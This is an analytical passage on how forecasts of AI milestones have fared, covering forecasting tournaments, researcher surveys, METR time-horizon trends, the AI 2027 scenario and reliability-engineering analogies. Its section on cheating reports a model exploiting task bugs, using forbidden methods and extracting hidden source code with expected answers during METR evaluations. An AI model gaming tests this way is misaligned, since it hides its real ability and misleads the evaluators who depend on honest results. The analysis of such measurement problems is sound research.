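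The figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because wide ranges overlap with more outcomes and Sievert and colleagues ran the test after the costs were known. It is still sensible to ask experts about features they can inspect now and to extrapolate from the records of other technologies, though the extrapolation works only if some of those technologies are similar enough to the new one.

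## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 domain experts and superforecasters spent four months answering questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened.

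Four of the outcomes concern AI capabilities. Three are results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
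|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress was faster than both groups thought likely in all four cases. How strongly this counts against them depends on how independent the outcomes are. Suppose each figure is the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. If the outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be 0.2% on the experts' figures and 0.003% on the superforecasters'. But better language models helped with all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the figures allow, the joint probability would equal each group's smallest figure, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts' misses would be strong evidence of bias if their joint probability were 0.2%, but could easily be bad luck if it were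 8.6%.

All four outcomes went beyond what AI systems could do in 2022, so these forecasts were extrapolations. Google's Minerva model, for example, had solved about half of the MATH problems that summer. Both groups gave the lowest probability to Olympiad gold, which was arguably the furthest from what existing systems could do. That fits the idea that error grows with distance, but the four tests have no common scale for measuring distance. There is also no matching set of forecasts about capabilities that AI systems already had, so we can't tell from the tournament whether the same people do better inside the observed range.

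Another problem with the Olympiad question is that it asked for a year. If no AI system had won gold by 2025, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have counted an error. The first date questions to resolve therefore tend to be those for which forecasters predicted too late a date. The benchmark questions asked for the best score by June 2025, so they would have resolved whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

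In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a result from a study with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had said that AI would not cross a critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The same caution applies to this result, because cases in which AI crosses a threshold later than expected take longer to be reported.

### The same tournament on climate technology

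XPT participants made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

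The domain experts expected faster progress in AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI questions, where even people who expected progress underestimated it. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the trend rule.

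### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so the forecasts are more than quick guesses.

Late in 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

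A reader's comment below that post makes the miss look smaller. The test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

With only 15 problems, a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more by luck about one time in six. The forecast was also for the best score of any model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate that model's true success rate. The forecast was still too low, but the result is weaker evidence of a four-year error than it appears from the percentages.

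In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median more than seven months before the end of the year.

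The experts' median implies 1.2 doublings in the 8.4 months from the survey's launch to the end of the year, or a doubling time of about seven months. A doubling time of four months would have taken the horizon from 1.5 to about 6.4 hours. The experts therefore expected growth to continue, but much more slowly than the recent trend. They expected it to slow further after 2026. The median expert forecast an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, only 1.2 doublings above 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' median date for reaching eight hours was 2028.

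Later measurements make the forecasts for the end of 2026 look low. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the Mythos preview's time horizon at 80% success at about 4 hours, which is above all three medians. METR's update the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

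### Predictions that came too early

In the best-known errors of earlier decades, researchers instead expected milestones too early. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they still could not.

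Both predictions were about capabilities far beyond the machines of the time, as an Olympiad gold medal was in 2022. If a capability's distance from existing systems determined whether forecasts were too early or too late, these forecasts should have erred in the same direction.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The predictions came from published statements, which are not a random sample because bold early dates are more likely to be published. Many of the statements were also vague, and Armstrong and Sotala had to assign a single year to each of these.

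Their collection can't show how often predictions of human-level AI are too late. No such system existed in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early. A prediction of 2080 may turn out to be fifty years too late, but nobody could have scored that error in 2012. The Olympiad question had the opposite limitation, because only a win earlier than predicted could produce a scored error by 2025. The record of forecasts will therefore look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on which kind of question someone collects.

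AI Impacts has avoided part of this problem by asking large groups of researchers about the same list of milestones, whatever they had said in public. Its 2016 survey was answered by 352 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. Chatbots could write passable essays several years before 2026, but robots did not meet the laundry milestone by 2022. Asterisk's count, which found equal numbers of early and late milestones, also comes from AI Impacts surveys.

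The two examples also suggest that no single correction would suit all forecasts of AI progress. Moving every date in the survey earlier would have improved the essay forecast but made the laundry forecast worse.

### Similar questions, different dates

AI Impacts also asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

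| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The researchers' forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than their date for all tasks, yet it is about seventy years later or more. People may picture an occupation as involving trust, responsibility or physical presence, and a "task" as something on a screen. Whatever the cause, the wording shifts the forecast by far more than the 14 years by which the date for tasks moved between 2016 and 2023. Anyone correcting these forecasts for bias would first have to decide which of the two dates the researchers believe.

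XPT participants contradicted themselves in a similar way. In a survey after the tournament, they estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, and the chance of such a rise from any cause by 2100. The second figure can't be lower, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. But Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports medians of 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100 for superforecasters, and of 15% and 5% for AI experts.

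The answer options can also affect forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel compared slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. Respondents also had to forecast what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, which is different from estimating the scenario's probability. In a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for changing how it reported the results.

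People may disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models with those of people, and it has announced that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which works with superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, noting that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024 and that the models now answer different questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that if enough models are tested, one will eventually meet the standard by chance. A forecast of when AI would match superforecasters could therefore count as right or wrong depending on who scores it.

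### AI 2027 on two measures

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes in detail how AI might automate AI research within a few years. Naam compares part of the scenario with what has happened since. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI systems can complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they can complete tasks that take people more than a year, as measured on a scale like METR's.

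Data from inside AI companies are very different. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that the scenario overestimated these lengths more than 100-fold and that the gap is growing.

Part of that gap comes from using a different measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task lengths are how long a skilled person new to the project takes, which is longer than someone already familiar with it would take. METR's tasks are also well specified and scored automatically, and AI systems do worse on messier work. *AI 2027* used METR's scale and, as Naam acknowledges, said that real work could differ a lot.

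The scenario was still too fast on its own scale. Naam also estimates METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability, and the result for OpenAI is about nine hours, or 33 times the real task length. Even a one-month horizon (167 hours) is 19 times as long as that estimate, and AI systems would need another 17 months to reach it at a doubling time of four months. That is a large miss for a scenario about the following two and a half years, though a scenario is only one of the paths its authors thought possible.

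On another measure, the *AI 2027* scenario may have been too slow. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

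METR's estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's forecast would still be about right at the bottom of that range. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

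If both comparisons hold, *AI 2027* overestimated how long a task AI could handle alone and underestimated how much AI would speed up research. The two errors are compatible, because METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. A lab can gain a lot from a system that reliably does ten-minute jobs, but this gain is easy to miss when focusing, as the scenario does, on long independent tasks.

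### Dates that move before the milestone arrives

Forecasters often change their dates for milestones that are still ahead. On 31 October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2028 for a weak form of general AI and 2040 for a strong one. By July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the strong one. AI Impacts' date for machines surpassing people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates than before.

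None of these changes is an error measured against an actual outcome. If a forecast moves from 2040 to 2032, at least one of the two dates will be wrong, but 2040 could still be closer. A change may also reflect different respondents or a different reading of the question.

A forecast date that keeps moving later does not prove that earlier forecasts were too optimistic. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived, the median waiting time is about 13.5 years. If a year passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median waiting time is still about 13.5 years, so the median date moves one year later even though the original forecast may have been correct.

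Repeated changes in one direction, if larger than such drift, can suggest that forecasters are slow to react to news, since forecasters who expect to name an earlier date next year should name it now. The panel's surveys allow a better comparison than most because many of the same people answered twice. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a single small change among people reacting to the same news, so it shows little about whether they had been slow to react.

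The longest-range forecasts remain untested. XPT superforecasters gave 2060 as the median date for an advanced AI system that meets four set criteria, and AI experts gave 2046, though only nine experts answered. In 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel thought it 80% likely that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happens. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (50% of 80%), and the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057.

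### Why the forecasts missed

Exponential growth bias could explain some of the recent underestimates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares tournament forecasts of spending on AI training with estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Both the experts and Epoch put current spending at $60 million, but the experts expected it to grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. After ten years, spending would be about six times as high at the experts' highest rate and almost 19 times as high at Epoch's lowest.

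This looks like the claimed pattern, in which experts are accurate about the known case and guess too low beyond it. However, Epoch's growth rates are estimates too, and the experts may have had reasons to think spending would slow. Growth bias also fits the benchmark results poorly. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially, and a forecaster who extended a steep rise in a straight line would soon have predicted a perfect score. And the bias can't explain why superforecasters expected 32 times more carbon capture than there was.

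AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, which would lead experts to give earlier dates than other people. The XPT experts did give earlier dates, but they were still too pessimistic about all four AI outcomes. So this selection effect may make experts' forecasts earlier than other people's without making them too early overall. The explanation fits Simon and Newell better, because they were predicting the success of their own research programme.

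Forecasters may also judge how hard a milestone is for AI by how hard it is for people. Yet AI reached the milestone of winning an Olympiad medal, which few people can do, before robots matched people at folding shirts, which almost anyone can do. Judging difficulty this way would make forecasts too late for tasks people find hard and too early for tasks they find easy. This explanation fits the essay and laundry forecasts, but anyone can find such a pattern after the event by choosing suitable examples.

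A more specific version concerns how easily a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a program can recognise success, as in mathematics and coding. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

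Forecasting tournaments and AI developers both favour questions whose answers are easy to check. A program can check the answers in MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and LiveCodeBench, so the resolved forecasts come mostly from the areas where training has worked best. Using the record of these forecasts to move every AI date earlier would also change the dates for research judgement, where the tests so far give no sign that forecasters have been too pessimistic.

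## Dating a threshold that no AI system has reached

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, a forecaster can date any future level by counting the doublings still to come and multiplying by the time each one takes:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

One milestone that METR projected in 2025 is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success. The milestone is about 31 times as long, or 4.97 doublings away. METR gives three doubling times, each for a trend that begins in a different year.

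| Trend starts in | Doubling time | One-month tasks (167 hours) | Three-month tasks (501 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | June 2027 |

Tripling the threshold adds 140 days at the fastest pace and 311 at the slowest. Switching from the fastest pace to the slowest delays the one-month milestone by almost 18 months. The threshold matters less because the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold but in direct proportion to the doubling time.

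The current level is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the one-month milestone would fall in January 2028 starting from the lower value and in April 2027 starting from the higher one.

The formula also depends on three disputed assumptions: that the time horizon is the right thing to measure, that 167 hours marks the milestone, and that the doubling time will stay constant.

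### Which stretch of the trend to extend

The three doubling times differ because recent growth has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, notes that METR had already reported a possible speed-up from 2024, based on only six data points. The commentary forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power, because a company can raise that fraction quickly only while it is small.

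So far, the long trend has done worse. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes relying on that trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month of making the forecasts, the researcher thought they were much too conservative.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. By that day, the slow, middle and fast lines from Opus 4.5 had reached about 9.5, 13 and 19 hours. The result fits the fast line best, but its confidence interval is too wide to rule out the middle one.

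The comparison also mixes two versions of the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected in March. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates it. If the true value is 20% lower, all three lines start lower, and even the fast one reaches only about 15 hours by 8 May, just below the minimum for Mythos. The date for one-month tasks, calculated from Opus 4.5, then becomes 29 to 63 days later.

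### How much the longest tasks decide

METR gives each AI system a set of software tasks, several times each, and records whether each attempt succeeds. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance of success is 50% at t = h, so h is the time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long an AI system can run unattended. In a note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR (2026) warns that many people overstate its precision.

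The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the level. For the January update, METR increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The old figures would have put one-month tasks in March 2028 instead of September 2027.

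Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. If a system succeeds on most of them, METR has few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%. Values at the top of the scale are then extrapolations that depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

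METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. The estimate fell because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering problems.

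Errors in estimated task length create a bias in the same direction. METR found that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. METR's attempt to remove this effect suggests a reduction of about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. This correction is itself an extrapolation, because METR added noise to the task lengths, saw how the horizon changed, and extended that relation back to zero noise.

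Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, which is some evidence that the original estimates may be too high. If the trend stayed the same, lower horizons would delay the forecast dates only modestly. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, which adds about 67 days at a doubling time of 131 days. But lowering the horizons of recent systems also takes half a doubling off the growth so far, which makes the estimated trend slower and delays the dates further.

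Tasks were already scarce when METR measured the leading systems of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which those systems' time horizons fell.

### When the system cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model exploited bugs or used methods that the task forbade. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert reports three possible horizons, none of which METR considers robust. The last column extrapolates each horizon from the date of METR's report, assuming it doubles every 131 days.

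| Scoring of cheating runs | Horizon | Date for one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | November 2027 |
| Excluded | about 71 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | already passed |

Hardly anyone would count the last row as reaching the milestone, since the measure is meant to test whether the system can do the work. But excluding the cheating runs is defensible, and it moves the date by almost a year.

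Later measurements rely less on this suite. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a popular contest in AI research and development. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues returned to measuring horizons, using much longer tasks. These allow longer horizons to be measured, but Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates.

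### A different measure of research work

OpenAI's own research work is less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on this work rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range allows a curve like METR's to be drawn through these figures. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changes. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach one month around May 2029, about 20 months later than METR's trend since 2023 implies.

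This calculation is rough because two points determine each curve exactly, leaving no data to test the fit, and because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. It still shows that choosing between two sensible measures of AI research ability can change the forecast date more than most of the disputes about METR's data would.

### Steady, faster or slower

METR defends the steady exponential partly because that curve fitted the data for systems released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early part of such a curve can move its ceiling enormously. The second reason shows that the data cannot locate a ceiling, but there could still be one.

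The Foundation for American Innovation considers the S-curve argument debunked, and notes in an essay that OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models on the day the University of Pennsylvania preprint by Ge and colleagues appeared. Those releases, like the later Mythos result, are evidence against the single S-curve but not against the two-part model.

The AI Futures Project gave substantial weight to accelerating growth in its model for *AI 2027*. One version started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, a sum that never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the modelled horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029.

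Critics objected that this date hardly depends on AI. The same curve would reach the milestone before 2030 even if it started at a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years. The 10% largely determines the date, but the forecasters had neither justified it nor allowed for uncertainty about it. The recent speed-up in METR's data was weak support, because a one-time change to a faster exponential would look the same.

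The forecasters replied that leaving out everything without good data would mean leaving out important influences. They conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but still thought acceleration plausible because the extra skill needed should shrink as tasks get longer. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks, for example, seems easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also withdrew one argument for faster growth, that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. Shortening this delay makes progress look faster than it is when measured by release date.

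Their main reply gives a reason to expect acceleration but doesn't give a rate, and the rate matters more when the threshold is further away. The next table starts from Opus 4.5 and uses 131 days for the first doubling.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | May 2027 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| Three months | September 2027 | March 2028 | January 2029 |
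| Ten years | June 2028 | February 2030 | June 2033 |

The three curves give dates within nine months of each other for one-month tasks, but five years apart for ten-year tasks. The data available in November 2025 could hardly distinguish between the curves, a point made in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong.

### New evidence of acceleration

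The best evidence for acceleration now is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast. But METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the public version of METR's chart without its trend lines and then with different ones. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matches the points quite well. METR argues against a jump alone. Zvi agrees that public models by themselves would allow that reading, but thinks the unreleased models on the chart exclude it.

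If a milestone is five doublings away and each doubling takes four months, the wait is 20 months. A one-time jump worth one doubling shortens the wait to 16 months, and growth at 1.63 times the old rate shortens it to about 12. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is a little over 16 months, so confusing a single jump with continuing acceleration makes little difference to the forecast. For a milestone ten doublings away, the wait is 36 months after the jump and 26 months with the acceleration.

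Forecasters have still reacted strongly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but calls for far more and better evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks these changes are in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting.

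### Moving the threshold

A forecast date can also change because the forecaster has changed the milestone. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that does an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person. One of its forecasters thought that a time horizon of a month and a half would be enough. Another chose ten years, to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work. The second threshold is 80 times the first, or 6.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the two forecasters' dates would differ by 28 months even if they agreed completely about the trend.

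Much of the recent debate concerns later milestones. Zvi distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks, and puts the chance of the first in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If this estimate differs from an earlier forecast for a superhuman coder, the difference may reflect the change of milestone as well as any change of opinion.

Two revisions to a forecast can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 35 months, because it is five doublings away and each takes seven months. New data then lower the estimated doubling time to four months, but the forecaster also decides that the milestone requires a horizon 13 times as long as first assumed. The milestone is now almost nine doublings away, which still takes about 35 months, so someone who tracked only the date would miss both revisions.

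Most survey respondents probably do not calculate this way. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can shift AGI forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, a ten-year shift is 28 doublings, which would make the threshold more than 200 million times as long.

### Breaking a milestone into parts

The third premise of the argument about expert bias is that unprecedented AI milestones lie outside the observed range. One-month tasks clearly lie outside it on METR's scale, since they are more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite used to derive these dates.

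Other milestones are only just outside the observed range. OpenAI's agents, for example, have completed 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks but have not yet reached 50%. If the success rate keeps rising by about three percentage points a month, they will reach 50% roughly five months after October. If the odds of success grow at a constant rate instead, they will take a little over three months. Such a forecast is still an extrapolation, but the choice of curve makes little difference to it.

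A distant milestone might also consist of parts that testers can already measure. Suppose a one-month project were simply 21 day-long tasks, all of which had to succeed. A system would need to succeed at each task about 97% of the time to have an even chance of finishing the project. At 80% per task, it would finish fewer than one project in 100.

Suppose a check after each day's work catches every failure, and the system may try each task up to three times. If the attempts are independent, its chance of completing each task rises from 80% to 99.2%, and its chance of finishing the project rises to about 85%. But the attempts may not be independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that a system always fails, so if all the failures in the example are of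 this kind, the chance of finishing stays below 1%.

Success rates on the individual parts are therefore not enough to make the forecast an interpolation. Testers must also have observed how often parts fail together, how well someone can catch the failures, and whether each part is as easy within the project as it is alone. A software company that builds the same type of website every month may know all this from its records, but for a new type of project, nobody has observed the parts in combination.

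METR's definition of a task adds a difficulty, because it excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A tester can't set the tenth step of such a task separately without supplying the knowledge gained in the first nine. So a milestone that splits easily into independent day-long parts is not a one-month task in METR's sense, and METR's trend was the wrong one to extend to forecast it.

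Engineers have had the same difficulty with equipment. For example, most failures in the electronic systems that Jones of NASA described did not come from failing components.

OpenAI's figures for separate kinds of work show how wide the remaining range can be. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, the agents would complete about 7% of such projects. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 25%, depending on how the successes overlap.

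AI has no record of success at some parts of a long research project. Such a project usually includes choosing what to study and how to test it, and AI models failed at this kind of work when they designed evaluations for METR. The work is also hard to train for, because it can take months to learn whether a research direction was good. A forecaster who breaks the project into parts must still guess when AI will first succeed at this one.

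## Where failure data stop being a guide to AI milestones

If 200 pumps run for 1,000 hours each and ten fail, the failure rate is about one per 20,000 hours of operation. Nobody can calculate a rate this way for an AI milestone that has not happened. Yet the argument about expert bias depends on the premise that what holds in other fields carries over to AI, and reliability engineering has the best records of failure.

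Failure data are a good guide in engineering when failures repeat, the equipment stays much the same, people agree on what counts as a failure, experts learn how their estimates turned out, and a known mechanism links the tests to real use. AI milestones meet few of these conditions in full, though engineering does not always meet them either.

### Events that happen only once

A milestone is a first achievement, so it happens only once and has no rate to estimate, but the attempts that lead up to it do repeat. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts about 24,000 such attempts in METR's January data release, enough to estimate how often an AI system succeeds at tasks of a given length. To forecast a milestone's date, a forecaster must also add a trend in success rates from each system to the next, which attempts by today's systems do not supply.

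One could also treat milestones as the repeated events and measure how early or late past forecasts were. But milestones are rarely independent of each other. For example, the four AI outcomes in the 2022 forecasting tournament were linked.

Engineers also have to judge events that have never happened, such as when they estimate how long a safety-critical program that has never failed will keep running.

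### Systems that have never failed

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what a perfect record is worth. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and its failure rate λ is constant but unknown. For a given λ, the chance of t failure-free hours is e^(−λt). With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, the probability density of λ after the test is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving s more hours is e^(−λs) for each λ, and averaging over all of them gives

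∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for another t hours and a 10% chance of running for another 9t. It must run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without a failure before it has a 50% chance of running for another billion.

The result depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini also give a general version, ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a, where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 1/2, another common way to express ignorance, the program has even odds of surviving another 3t, so the test would still have to last 38,000 years.

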